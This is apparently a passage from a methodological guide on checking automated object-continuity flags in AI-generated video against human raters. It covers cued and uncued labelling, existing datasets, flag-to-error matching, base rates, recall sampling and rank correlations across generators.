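A rater asked "Does the red cup vanish?" will watch the cup, so cued judgments like this one measure whether people can see an error when they look for it. Uncued judgments measure whether people notice an error without being told what to look for, since a rater asked "Is anything wrong with this video?" may be watching the woman's face instead.

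The difference can greatly change a flag's measured precision. Suppose the cup vanishes in 20 clips. Cued raters see all 20 errors, but uncued raters report only 12. The software flags 18 of the 20, including 11 of the 12 that uncued raters reported, and nothing else. Against the cued labels, its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 90 percent. Against the uncued labels, recall is about the same (11 of 12), but precision falls to 61 percent because seven real disappearances now count as false alarms. The cued result is the right one for debugging a generator, and the uncued one for learning what will bother an audience.

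VidMotion is cued, meaning that every video comes with one designated moving object and the raters judge only that object. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that watch video, has a cued task with time labels. The task names an object, such as a pink car, and lists each moment when it stops being visible or identifiable. If the car returns and disappears again, that counts as a second event, but a continuing absence does not. This is a sensible way to count repeated disappearances, but as worded it would also count a car that passes behind a truck, so a continuity study also has to ask why the object disappeared.

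GeneVA's human judgments are uncued. Each crowdworker watched the video to the end, then went back through it to mark whatever seemed wrong. Kang and colleagues allowed at most five marks per video because they wanted the faults that a typical viewer would notice, and because pilot participants had understood "artifact" in different ways.

In *Verus-Insight*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had annotators inspect the videos in Verus-Bench, a test set of 96 real and 96 generated videos, frame by frame without naming an object in advance. This method falls between recording what viewers notice unprompted and telling them where to look. It will turn up half-second errors that a viewer at normal speed would miss, so a flag's recall against such labels is weak evidence of how well it detects what audiences notice.

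How carefully annotators look probably affects how many faults they report. GeneVA has about one reported fault per video, *Spotlight* 2.7 and Verus-Bench 3.4 per generated video, even though GeneVA used older generators. Part of the gap comes from clip length, since the rates per second of video are much closer, at 0.31 reports for GeneVA and 0.41 for *Spotlight*. The videos and annotators also differ, so these counts can't isolate the effect of the instructions, but they are still a good reason not to compare a flag's recall across datasets.

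Even the cue marking which object to judge can reveal whether the software flagged it. If the study highlights only flagged objects, raters will soon learn that a highlighted object is suspect, so the study should also highlight unflagged ones. Playing the tracker's outline over the video is worse, because the outline disappears when the tracker loses the cup. Outlining the object on a still from the start of the clip avoids that hint and keeps the video uncluttered.

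A study that needs both kinds of judgment can get them from the same people by asking the open question first. Once people have been asked about the cup in a clip, they can no longer watch that clip naively.

The wording also has to allow for the same absences as the flag's rule. *HALLELUAI* (2026), which describes a system for making video from still images, defines an implausible disappearance as one "without occlusion, exit from the field of view, or other reasonable explanation". It separately defines changes in an object's shape, colour or identity that have no cause. For moving cameras, *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) counts a subject as having disappeared only if it vanishes while the camera is still pointing at it. These definitions come from instructions for AI models, but they would work just as well on a form for people.

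The two sets of instructions differ, however, in how noticeable an error must be. *HALLELUAI* tells its model to remember small objects, while *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* asks only for violations that "a layperson would immediately notice as impossible". A cup that disappears for 12 frames might count as an error under the first but not the second.

Researchers must also decide whether to show raters the prompt. In GeneVA, raters saw it while marking faults, and videos that didn't match their prompt received about 1.5 reports each, compared with about 1 for the others. The mismatched videos may have been worse in other ways, and some raters may also have reported a missing element of the prompt as a fault in the video. Hiding the prompt during the continuity questions keeps such reports out of the labels.

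### Finding vanished and changed objects in existing datasets

Using existing labels would save a lot of work. *Spotlight* paid annotators $1.10 per video, which it equates to $13 an hour, and this implies about five minutes per video. At that speed, three raters for each of 1,000 clips would need about 250 hours in total. But most published datasets cover every kind of visual fault, and the recall of a flag for cups that disappear should not be lowered by unflagged errors of other kinds, such as a hand with six fingers.

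| Dataset | Who looked, and at what | What they recorded | Can a user pick out vanished and changed objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VidMotion, by Zhan and colleagues | Three trained annotators per video, one designated object | Three scores, a confidence level and causes from a list of 12 | Not from the scores; the causes help only if the list has separate entries for them |
| GeneVA, by Kang and colleagues | One crowdworker per video, anything wrong | Up to five faults, each with one of five categories, a description and an optional box | Only by reading the descriptions |
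| BrokenVideos, by Lin and colleagues | Annotators looking for any fault | Masks and a category for each faulty region | Partly: sudden disappearance and identity swap share a subcategory |
| Verus-Bench, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues | Annotators going frame by frame, anything wrong | 326 faults in 18 categories, each with a description, a time interval and boxes | Yes, by sorting the descriptions |
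| DAVID-X, by Ding and colleagues | Annotators looking for any fault | A category, frame range, points and explanation for each fault | Only by reading the explanations |

Existing error categories are usually too broad to isolate continuity errors. GeneVA's categories are shape, motion, physics, visual artifacts and "other", and a vanished cup could reasonably go under any of the last three. In DAVID-X, 57 percent of the defects fall under "object inconsistency", which covers any illogical change in an object's shape, size, colour or detail. A cup that becomes a mug would be grouped with many defects like a cup's wobbly rim.

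BrokenVideos gives "sudden disappearance or identity swap" as its example of a scene that makes no causal sense. It has a separate subcategory for changes in an object's properties, such as clothing that keeps changing colour. The labels can therefore distinguish some identity drift from sudden breaks, but they can't show whether a cup disappeared or turned into a mug.

Written descriptions are more useful here than any of these categories. One person could sort the 326 findings in Verus-Bench into "vanished", "appeared", "changed" and "other" in a day, and ideally a second person would repeat part of the work. GeneVA has about 16,000 descriptions, so they would first have to be narrowed down with a keyword search, which would miss descriptions like "where did the dog go". GeneVA also has only one annotator per video, because Kang and colleagues spent their budget on more videos instead.

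In VidMotion, a cause enters the final labels only if all three annotators selected it. Suppose an object vanishes and each annotator, working independently, has an 80 percent chance of selecting the right cause. All three will select it only 51 percent of the time, while at least two will do so 90 percent of the time. The strict rule keeps doubtful causes out, as Zhan and colleagues intended. When the labels are used to test a flag, however, a correct flag on a dropped error counts as a false alarm, and recall looks better than it is because the remaining errors are mostly obvious ones.

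With any of these datasets, each rater's answers are worth keeping where available, because a user can then try a majority rule as well as the strict one.

### Checks on the raters

Raters shouldn't know which generator made a clip, whether the clip is real or whether the software flagged it. Hiding the flag is the easiest of these to get wrong. A rater who knows a clip was flagged will look harder for an error and may accept a doubtful one, which raises the measured precision. Raters should therefore see flagged and unflagged clips in one shuffled list.

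Differences in file format can undo this blinding. Zhang, Yu and colleagues converted all their clips to the same resolution, frame rate and bitrate, and removed the sound and any frames that replayed the source video. But their system produces pictures of only 320 by 192 pixels, and enlarging them to 1280 by 720 does not add detail. An attentive rater could have learned to recognise its clips by their softness. Conversion can also repeat or drop frames, so the flag should run on the converted files that the raters watch. Otherwise frame 111 may be a different picture in the two versions.

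Training helps raters interpret the question the same way. Zhan and colleagues' 21 annotators were students and researchers with experience in video understanding. They received training, saw examples with reference labels and completed a trial assessment. Kang and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a three-minute tutorial. More training makes the answers more uniform, but it also makes the raters less like an ordinary audience. For uncued judgments, a short introduction to the controls may be better than a list of typical errors. The training examples should not come from the flag's own output, because raters would then learn the software's criteria for an error.

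Gold-standard trials are clips with a known answer, hidden among the others to catch people who click without watching. Zhang, Yu and colleagues admitted only raters who got at least 8 of 10 qualification questions right, and their 20 raters answered 90 percent of the hidden attention checks correctly. For the cup flag, good gold-standard trials would be a real clip in which the cup comes back from behind the pillar and an edited copy in which it doesn't.

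A test needs clips both with and without errors, because one made only of faulty clips favours people who report errors everywhere. *Spotlight* selected annotators who found at least three errors per video and described them in at least eight words. In the dataset, 484 of the 600 videos have three or more errors, and the selection rule may have raised that number. Evaluators later checked 100 of the annotations and judged 93 percent of the explanations and 99 percent of the time segments correct. They checked only existing annotations, so the results do not show how many errors the annotators missed.

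Repeated trials show the same clip to the same person twice, far enough apart that the person is unlikely to remember their first answer. They reveal guessing, fatigue and a standard that shifts during the session. In the study by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, raters gave the same answer on 93.5 percent of repeated items. Repeated trials can't reveal a consistent blind spot, however, because a rater who always watches faces will miss an error involving the cup both times and still appear perfectly reliable.

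Pairwise studies also need to check for side bias, because some people favour whichever clip is on the left. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the left clip won 51.4 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is compatible with chance. In a study of single clips, the viewing order can bias judgments instead, and giving each rater a different random order keeps the same clips from always coming last, when raters are tired.

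### A labelling form for the cup clip

On the form below, raters answer the uncued questions first and can't return to them. The form has a separate answer for raters who assume that the woman put the cup down, to distinguish them from those who never noticed. Before collecting any answers, the researchers should decide whether "she could have put it down" counts as an error and how many of the three raters must agree.

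Part 1: Watch the clip once, at normal speed, to the end.

1. Did anything vanish, appear from nowhere or turn into something else without a reasonable explanation? (Yes / No / Not sure)
2. If yes, name each object and choose what happened to it. (Vanished / Appeared / Changed suddenly / Changed gradually)
3. For each object you named, go back to the first frame in which you can tell that something is wrong, and click where the object is or should be. Do not add errors that you discover while searching.
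4. Did you notice any other kind of fault? Describe it in a few words.

In Part 2, the still picture shows the start of the clip with the red cup outlined. You may now replay, pause and step through the clip.

5. Does the cup go out of sight at any point? (No / Yes, and it comes back / Yes, and it stays away / Cannot tell)
6. If it does, what explains its absence? (Something hides it the whole time / It leaves the picture / She could have put it down / Nothing explains all of it / Cannot tell)
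7. Whenever you can see a cup in her hand, is it the same one as at the start? (Yes / No, it changes suddenly / No, it changes gradually / Cannot tell)
8. If something is wrong with the cup, in which frame does it first show?
9. How sure are you of your answers about the cup? (Very / Fairly / Not very)

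## Calculating precision and recall

After the raters finish, each clip has a list of errors they marked and a list of flags the software raised. Researchers then have to decide which flags match which errors. Precision and recall can change a great deal depending on the matching rule, so researchers should write it down before they see any results.

### Matching a flag to an error

A flag matches an error if both concern the same object and their times differ by no more than a stated tolerance. No flag or error can be matched more than once. The table applies these rules to three invented eight-second clips, with a tolerance of 12 frames (half a second).

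| Clip | Errors that raters marked | Flags that the software raised |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cup vanishes at frame 40 and soon returns; cup vanishes again at frame 111; scarf changes colour at frame 150 | Cup vanished, frame 115; cup vanished, frame 121; scarf changed, frame 158 |
| B | Lamp appears from nowhere at frame 70 | Chair vanished, frame 72 |
| C | None | None |

In clip A, the flag at frame 115 matches the second disappearance, at frame 111, and the scarf flag matches the scarf error. The flag at frame 121 is also within 12 frames of the second disappearance, but that error is already matched, so the flag counts as a false alarm. The first disappearance has no match. In clip B, the flag comes two frames after the error but concerns a different object, so it doesn't match. Two of the four flags match and two of the four errors match, so precision and recall are both 50 percent. With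 a tolerance of six frames, the scarf flag would no longer match, and both would drop to 25 percent.

A wide tolerance counts more matches that happen by chance. Twelve frames on either side of an error cover 25 of the 192 frames in a clip, so a flag placed at random would match about 13 percent of the time. With 48 frames on either side, it would match about half the time. Gradual drift has no clear first frame, so it makes more sense to require that the flagged and marked stretches overlap.

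A tracker's flag and a rater's report can concern the same object but mark different positions. Suppose a woman carries a cup behind a pillar and comes out without it. The tracker's last outline of the cup is to the left of the pillar, but the rater will click on her empty hand to the right. Comparing the two positions would reject a correct flag. If the rater also clicks on the cup in an earlier frame, where it is still visible, that click falls inside the tracker's outline, so the two reports can be matched.

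Raters and software may also classify the same error differently. When a cup turns into a mug, a rater may report one change while the software flags a vanished cup and a new mug. If a match required the same error type, this would count as one missed error and two false alarms. The matching in *Spotlight* ignores error categories because annotators interpret the same error differently. Merging continuity flags that concern the same place and moment before matching them also helps.

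Flags and errors have to be paired across the whole clip at once. Suppose the cup flickers, with errors at frames 100 and 110 and flags at frames 108 and 118. Pairing the closest two first joins the flag at 108 to the error at 110 and gives only one match, because the remaining flag at 118 is too far from the error at 100. Pairing 108 with 100 and 118 with 110 gives two matches. Standard software can find the best set of pairs, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

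*Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos* (Yadav, Kurian and colleagues, 2026) used this algorithm to score VLM-based error detectors on *Spotlight*'s clips, with a slightly different rule. Like *Spotlight*, it uses a language model to rate how similar two descriptions of an error are, and measures what share of the predicted time segment lies inside the annotated one. *Spotlight* requires both scores to reach 0.7, while this paper requires only their average to.

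One example in *Spotlight*'s instructions to the language model gives 6 out of 10 to a pair of descriptions, one of a motorcyclist's head collapsing in the mud and the other of the rider and motorcycle disappearing into it. That pair can never match under the original rule, but it matches under the averaged rule if at least 80 percent of the predicted segment lies inside the annotated one. The change of rule may have a large effect. With the same model (Qwen3-VL-8B) and the same six prompts, *Spotlight* reports 13 percent recall, and Yadav and colleagues report 38 percent. They scored different selections of clips, but that alone is unlikely to triple recall.

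The time score also favours short predictions, because a very short segment inside a long annotated one gets full marks. Yadav and colleagues used an automated search to design their detector, and the best program it produced cuts every segment to 0.6 seconds or less, although the annotated segments average 2.49 seconds. The search probably favoured this program because short segments score well.

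### Counting videos, objects or events

The same three clips give three different results depending on the unit:

| Unit | Flagged | Faulty | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | A and B | A and B | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Object | Cup, scarf, chair | Cup, scarf, lamp | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Event | 4 flags | 4 errors | 2 | 50% | 50% |

Clip B is a success when counting by video, even though the software flagged a chair and the error involved a lamp. Counting by object also makes the cup a success, although the software missed its first disappearance. The video count is enough if the flags are only used to accept or reject whole clips, but a reviewer who jumps straight to each flagged moment needs the event count.

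Counting events requires a rule for when one ends and the next begins. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* counts every new disappearance as a separate event. Under that rule, a flickering object could produce dozens of events, so in a continuity study it may help to merge those less than half a second apart.

Results also depend on whether researchers add up the counts from all clips or calculate a score for each clip and average the scores. Yadav and colleagues average a score called F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

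$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Clip A has an F1 of 67 percent and clip B has an F1 of 0, so their average is 33 percent. Counting all the events together gives 50 percent. Yadav and colleagues leave out clips like C, which has no errors and no flags, so adding more of them would not change either figure. But if the software raised one false alarm in clip C, that clip would score 0 and the average would fall to 22 percent.

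### Matching by time alone in IntPhys2-Timing

Some datasets record when an error happens but not where. IntPhys2 is a set of paired synthetic videos. One video in each pair shows a physically possible event, and the other shows an impossible one, such as an object vanishing. In *PhysTrace*, Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026) added the times of the violations and called the result IntPhys2-Timing. They dropped seven of the 506 pairs because the two videos were identical. For each of the remaining 499 pairs, they looked for the point where events in the impossible video start to differ from those in the possible one, then adjusted the boundaries of the violation by hand. These times are probably more reliable than most, because annotators of ordinary generated clips have no matching video to compare with.

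For each video, Yoo and colleagues took the one-second interval where their system's score was lowest. If that interval overlapped the marked violation at all, the video counted as a hit. They used only eight of the 16 video categories for this test, leaving out those with ambiguous objects, heavy occlusion or clutter. Judging by the published percentages, 283 videos remained. The hit rate was between 70 and 77 percent, depending on which language model the system used. With the best model, it was 95 percent for objects that changed their appearance and 68 percent for objects that vanished or appeared.

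These scores come from a VLM and an embedding model, not a tracker. For each two-second window of the video, the VLM writes a short description of what should be visible, given what has happened so far. The embedding model turns the description and the window into embeddings, and the score is their cosine similarity. A low score means that the video does not fit the description. The hit rates therefore measure how well the two models find violations together.

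Every test video contains one violation, and the system must pick exactly one interval in each, so precision and recall are equal. Neither measures how often the system would raise false alarms on clean videos. Some hits also come from luck. The videos last about 10.6 seconds, so a random one-second guess would overlap a two-second violation about three times in ten.

Yoo and colleagues did use the possible videos in a separate test, where the system was right if the impossible video had the lower minimum score of the pair. It was right for 67.2 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But a single generated clip has no matching video to compare it with, so flagging it requires a threshold score. Yoo and colleagues mention 0.16 as a possible threshold.

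Running a tracker flag on the 499 impossible videos would measure its recall, and running it on their possible counterparts would measure its false alarms in nearly identical scenes.

### A worked example with 1,000 clips

Suppose raters label 1,000 clips and find an error in 50 of them. The software flags 40 of these 50 faulty clips and 95 of the 950 clean ones. Counting by video:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{40}{50} = 80\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{40}{40+95} = \frac{40}{135} \approx 30\%$$

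The software flags 95 of the 950 clean clips, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Even at this rate, false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than two to one, because there are 19 clean clips for every faulty one.

Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 clips are faulty, and the software has the same recall and false-alarm rate. It flags 160 faulty clips and 80 clean ones, so precision rises to 67 percent. The flag is no better than before. For a base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the general formula is:

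$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

| Faulty clips per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 80% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 80% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 80% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 80% |

The last row corresponds to an even mix of good and bad clips. If a developer measured 89 percent precision on that mix and then ran the flag on a service where one clip in fifty is faulty, six out of seven flags would be wrong.

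The formula can convert precision from one base rate to another only if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, and they may not. For example, prompts that send people behind pillars produce more errors, but they also give the tracker more chances to lose objects in clean clips. The false-alarm rate should therefore be measured on the kind of clips the flag will check.

The base rate can change which of two detectors is better. Yadav and colleagues tested two detectors built on the same VLM, using 499 generated clips of impossible events and 400 real clips. One was the VLM fine-tuned on labelled clips, and the other placed the unchanged VLM inside a program designed by an automated search. The fine-tuned model correctly described the event in 62 percent of the impossible clips and raised false alarms on 15.2 percent of the real ones. For the program, the rates were 49 percent and 7.5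 percent. On this mix, where more than half the clips are faulty, the fine-tuned model has the higher F1 (0.59 against 0.52). If only one clip in twenty were faulty and everything else stayed the same, precision would be about 16 percent for the fine-tuned model and 22 percent for the program, and the program would have the higher F1 (0.30 against 0.25).

Tuning a detector only on faulty clips can be even worse. Yadav and colleagues also took detectors tuned only on generated clips from *Spotlight* and ran them unchanged on the real clips. Each detector raised false alarms on at least 99.5 percent of the real clips.

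Accuracy, the share of all clips that the software gets right, hides these problems. In the first version of the example, the flag is right about 895 of the 1,000 clips, but software that never flagged anything would be right about 950. When errors are common, software that flags everything also has high accuracy. Sugiyama and Kataoka (2025), in *Simple Visual Artifact Detection in Sora-Generated Videos*, labelled 300 frames and found mismatched or vanishing objects or body parts in 241 of them. Their best classifier for this fault was 95 percent accurate, but answering "yes" for every frame would have been about 80 percent accurate. Precision and recall cannot be calculated from the accuracy figure alone.

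The share of flagged clips is also a poor estimate of the error rate. When 50 clips are faulty, the software flags 13.5 percent of all clips, and when 200 are faulty, it flags 24 percent. A generator with four times as many faulty clips therefore gets less than twice as many flags.

### Estimating recall from a sample of unflagged clips

Labelling all 1,000 clips is expensive. Suppose raters label all 135 flagged clips but only 200 of the 865 unflagged ones, chosen at random. They confirm the 40 correct flags and find errors in two of the 200 unflagged clips.

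It would be wrong to say that the software caught 40 of the 42 known errors and has a recall of 95 percent. The two errors came from less than a quarter of the unflagged clips. One percent of the sample was faulty, and one percent of 865 is about 9, so:

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{40}{40 + 8.65} \approx 82\%$$

This is close to the true 80 percent, but partly by luck, because the error rate among all unflagged clips could plausibly be much lower or higher than the sample's one percent. For two errors in 200 clips, the exact binomial 95 percent interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.57 percent. That means between 1 and 31 missed errors, and a recall between 56 and 97 percent.

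The upper end of the recall range is slightly too high. Raters have already found two missed errors, so recall cannot exceed 40 out of 42, or 95 percent. The binomial calculation allows a higher figure because it treats the 865 clips as an unlimited population. The hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the actual number of clips, gives 2 to 28 missed errors and a recall of 59 to 95 percent, which is still a very wide range.

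The confidence interval for recall is wide because the estimate depends on only two clips with errors. Each error in the sample represents about 4.3 errors in the full set. If raters had found one error instead of two, estimated recall would be 90 percent, and if they had found three, it would be 76 percent. A rater who misses one error can therefore change the estimate by several points. Even if raters had found no errors, about 16 could remain among the unflagged clips by the same binomial method, so recall could be as low as 72 percent.

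Labelling more unflagged clips narrows the uncertainty in recall slowly. If raters labelled 400 unflagged clips and found four errors, the recall estimate would stay at 82 percent and the bottom of the binomial range would rise from 56 to about 65 percent. Sampling more heavily where missed errors are likely often works better, such as among near-miss clips, where an object was missing for slightly less time than the threshold. Each error then has to be weighted by one divided by the fraction of its group that raters labelled. If they label every near-miss clip and one in six of the rest, an error counts once in the first group and six times in the second.

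Precision is easier to measure than recall because raters have checked every flag. It is exactly 40 out of 135 for these clips. As an estimate for future clips of the same kind, it has a 95 percent range of about 22 to 38 percent.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the flag fires when an object has been missing without explanation for at least 12 frames. Changing that minimum changes both precision and recall. The table uses invented counts for the same 1,000 clips, 50 of which are faulty.

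| Shortest absence flagged | Faulty clips flagged | Clean clips flagged | Precision | Recall | Faulty share of unflagged clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 frames | 48 | 300 | 14% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 12 frames | 40 | 95 | 30% | 80% | 1.2% |
| 24 frames | 30 | 20 | 60% | 60% | 2.1% |
| 48 frames | 18 | 2 | 90% | 36% | 3.3% |

Lowering the limit cannot reduce recall when whole clips are counted, because every clip flagged under the higher limit is still flagged. Precision usually falls, as it does here, but it doesn't have to.

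The 4-frame limit suits a reviewer who wants to find nearly every error. Watching all 1,000 clips takes more than two hours, while the 348 it flags take about 46 minutes and include all but two of the faulty clips. If that is too long, the 12-frame limit reduces the viewing time to 18 minutes but misses ten faulty clips.

For a gate, the last column matters most. With no gate, 5 percent of the clips that go out are faulty. The 4-frame limit reduces this to 0.3 percent but throws away 300 good clips, which is acceptable only if they are easy to remake. The 24-frame limit loses just 20 good clips and cuts the faulty share by a little more than half. The 48-frame limit is best for a developer who wants a small collection of real disappearances to study and doesn't need all of them, because 18 of the 20 clips it flags are faulty.

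F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but few users of a flag value them equally. The fact that F1 is highest at 24 frames is therefore not a reason to choose 24 frames.

Yadav and colleagues found a similar trade-off between recall and precision when they prompted the same VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, in different ways. Asking about each of six error types separately produced about 14 reports per clip, with 37 percent recall and 9 percent precision. Asking the model to reason step by step produced 3.3 reports per clip, with 22 percent recall and 17 percent precision. The program from their automated search did better than the step-by-step prompt on both measures, with 33 percent recall and 20 percent precision, so a better detector can partly avoid the trade-off.

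They also ran the search to maximize *Spotlight*'s original score, which rewards matched errors but doesn't penalize unmatched reports. The resulting program made 1,351 reports per clip and matched 84 percent of the errors, with a precision of 0.2 percent.

### The nearest published results

A literature search found no study that reports precision and recall for tracker-based flags against human-marked continuity errors in generated videos. Such a study may use different terms, or a company may have kept one unpublished. The closest result comes from MotionInsight, an evaluator by Zhan and colleagues that combines point tracks with a vision-language model (VLM).

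MotionInsight starts from a named object, such as a volleyball. SAM 3 outlines the object, and a point tracker called CoTracker3 follows points sampled inside the outline. Another program, ViPE, estimates the camera's movement to separate it from the object's own. A small network condenses the tracks and camera movement into embeddings. The VLM receives these with ordinary video frames, then writes an explanation and gives the object three scores, including one for consistency.

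Zhan and colleagues first trained the system to connect the tracking data with language, using 80,721 automatically generated questions and answers about motion. They then used reinforcement learning on the human labels in VidMotion, rewarding the system for scores close to the human ones and for picking the right cause of a failure from four options.

The explanations were tested by comparing the causes of failure that GPT-5.1 assigned to them, from a list of 12, with the causes that annotators had chosen.

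| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MotionInsight | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-3-VL-8B, the untrained base model | 0.20 | 0.12 |

About three in four of the causes MotionInsight flagged were in the human labels (precision), and it flagged a little under two thirds of the labelled causes (recall). These figures do not measure the tracker alone, because the VLM makes the decision and receives the video as well as the tracks. The VLM was also trained on 5,493 labelled videos that use the same 12 causes, whereas the prompt for the other models describes the three scores but does not list the causes. Some of the gap to GPT-5.4 therefore probably comes from training on what annotators tend to report. In a separate comparison with the same kind of training, replacing the tracking data with ordinary frames reduced agreement with human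 consistency scores by about a third. This suggests that the tracks help, but the comparison did not cover the causes.

The unit is also different, since a match means that the system named the right kind of failure for an object it had been told to examine, without having to find when the failure happened. The causes also cover jerky movement and impossible physics, so the combined figures do not show how well the system recognised an object that vanished. The labels keep only causes that all three annotators selected, which probably lowers measured precision and raises recall.

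*Spotlight* reports results for objects that appear or disappear, but from VLMs without a tracker. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 9.0 percent of these errors, and Qwen3-VL-8B with its six prompts matched 1.5 percent. New human annotators matched only 12.1 percent, so these figures partly reflect strict matching and differences between annotators.

*Long Time No See* (2026) also tests automated object tracks directly against human judgments, but on real video. It compares software's record of which objects are in view in first-person kitchen recordings with the majority vote of human raters. Over 4,102 judgments, precision was 81.2 percent and recall was 62.7 percent, so the software failed to confirm more than a third of the objects that people could see. It was designed to leave doubtful objects unconfirmed, which is sensible for its purpose, but a continuity flag that treated every unconfirmed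 object as vanished would raise many false alarms.

The same study shows how to calculate a range when many judgments come from the same video. If the software can't recognise a certain kettle, it will fail on that kettle repeatedly, so the 4,102 judgments hold less information than 4,102 independent ones would. To account for this, the study draws whole videos at random from the 30 available, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result, and does this 2,000 times. For recall, this gave a 95 percent range of 54.9 to 68.5 percent. Recall in individual kitchens ran from 39 to 75 percent.

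*PEDRA* (2025) applies something close to a plain tracker flag to pedestrians in generated videos. It reports the share of tracks that end in the central 80 percent of the picture's width and height, and treats a higher share than in real video as a sign of poor quality. It has no human labels, so precision is unknown, but it can be roughly estimated from the comparison with real video. Suppose 15 percent of tracks end this way in generated videos and 10 percent in real ones. If the tracker fails equally often on both, about a third of the flags on generated video are correct. If it fails more often on generated video, precision is lower.

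## Interpreting the rank correlations that studies report

Several studies compare continuity scores with human judgments but report rank correlations instead of precision and recall. They rank a set of video generators by an automated score and by people's preferences, then calculate how well the two rankings match, which is called model-level agreement. A close match is good evidence that the score can help someone choose a generator, but much weaker evidence that a flag on a single clip is correct.

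### Win ratios, Spearman correlation and pairwise agreement

Suppose raters watch pairs of clips from four generators and choose the clip in which objects persist better. A generator gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and its win ratio is its points divided by its number of comparisons. With six wins, two ties and two losses, the win ratio is 0.70. The same calculation gives win ratios for the software if the clip with the higher continuity score counts as the winner. The values below are invented.

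| Generator | Win ratio from raters | Rank | Win ratio from software | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 |
| C | 0.40 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 |
| D | 0.20 | 4 | 0.30 | 4 |

Spearman's correlation compares the two sets of ranks. If $d$ is the difference between a generator's two ranks, $n$ is the number of generators and there are no ties, then:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

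B and C have swapped places, so each has a rank difference of 1 and the squared differences add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. It would be 1 if the orders were identical and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

Some papers also give Kendall's tau, which is based on every pair of generators. Here, raters and software agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same data, so a tau from one paper isn't comparable to a Spearman correlation from another.

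Pairwise agreement is the share of clip pairs in which the raters preferred the clip with the higher score. If there are no ties, guessing gives 50 percent.

None of these measures uses a threshold, so they can't show how often a flag is right. Suppose four clips have permanence scores of 98, 95, 90 and 85 percent, and raters put them in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. A rule that flags every clip below 80 percent flags none of them. If a worse tracker lowers every score by 20 points, the correlation is still 1, but the same rule flags all four.

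### PersistBench: a close match on a narrow question

He and colleagues compared 12 systems, which makes 66 pairs, with 24 cases for each pair. They divided the resulting 1,584 comparisons into 66 questionnaires. Raters saw two generated videos alongside the real reference video and a copy of it with the target object highlighted in cyan. They could pause, replay and slow down the videos.

Each questionnaire also contained a gold-standard trial and a repeated trial with the two videos swapped. He and colleagues excluded the whole questionnaire if the rater preferred a generated video to the real one in the gold-standard trial, or changed their choice in the repeated trial. This left 864 comparisons, equivalent to 36 full questionnaires, so each system appears in 144 comparisons on average.

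Across the 12 systems, the Spearman correlation between human and automated win ratios was 0.944 for permanence, 0.566 for motion and 0.986 for appearance. He and colleagues point out that these figures measure agreement between rankings, not the accuracy of the scores.

The permanence question was almost the same as the metric's definition. Raters decided which video contained the target object for longer, ignoring how it looked or moved. The metric counts the frames in which the software finds the object, and the instructions for its VLM also allow changes in appearance. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that the software measures how long an object stays in the video about as well as people do when they are told which object to watch. It doesn't show that a low score marks something a viewer would notice or call an error.

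The study also dropped comparisons in which a rater answered "not sure" or either video had no valid automated score. This left 826 comparisons for permanence, 676 for motion and 675 for appearance. Motion and appearance probably lost more comparisons because their scores use only frames in which SAM 2 finds the object, so a video without such frames has no score. The appearance correlation may therefore leave out many of the clearest disappearances. The permanence score is less affected because it counts a lost object as zero.

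The systems also differed widely, which makes them easier to rank. For moving objects that had left the view of the input video, permanence scores ranged from about 4 percent for the weakest system to 87 percent for the strongest. A score can be wrong on many individual clips and still rank those two systems correctly.

A separate test by He and colleagues, without human raters, shows that the choice of tracker can change the order of systems when their scores are close. They replaced SAM 2 with the newer SAM 3.1 and ranked the 12 systems again on 200 videos. The old and new permanence rankings had a correlation of 0.93 for the parts in which the object had left the input view, but only 0.78 for the parts in which it was still in view, where many systems score between 96 and 100 percent.

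Better generators may be better at everything, in which case almost any quality score would match the human ranking. He et al. provide some evidence that the permanence ranking reflects more than general quality. They also scored the videos with WorldScore, a benchmark of general video quality and consistency. For objects outside the input view, its six measures had correlations between −0.25 and 0.50 with the permanence score.

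Permanence is harder to separate from appearance. The software's scores for the two are so closely correlated across the 12 systems that the appearance score might have matched the human permanence ranking nearly as well as the permanence score did. The two high correlations with human rankings therefore do not independently confirm that the software can distinguish a vanished cup from a changed one.

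### MBench and WorldMemBench

In MBench, Zhang and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of videos and choose the one that better preserved a particular property, such as a person's identity, or declare a tie. They used the majority answer and left out pairs for which all three answers differed.

The Spearman correlation for identity was 0.86 across eight generators that continue a video from text, and 0.71 across six that respond to camera or movement controls. Kendall's tau was 0.71 for the text-driven generators and 0.60 for the control-driven ones. If there were no ties, these tau values mean that people and software agreed on the order of 24 of the 28 text-driven pairs and 12 of the 15 control-driven pairs.

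The number of judgments behind each pair of generators is small. The text-driven group had 1,020 judgments. If each was one annotator's response to one pair of videos, that makes about 340 video pairs, or 12 for each pair of generators. Only some of those videos test human identity.

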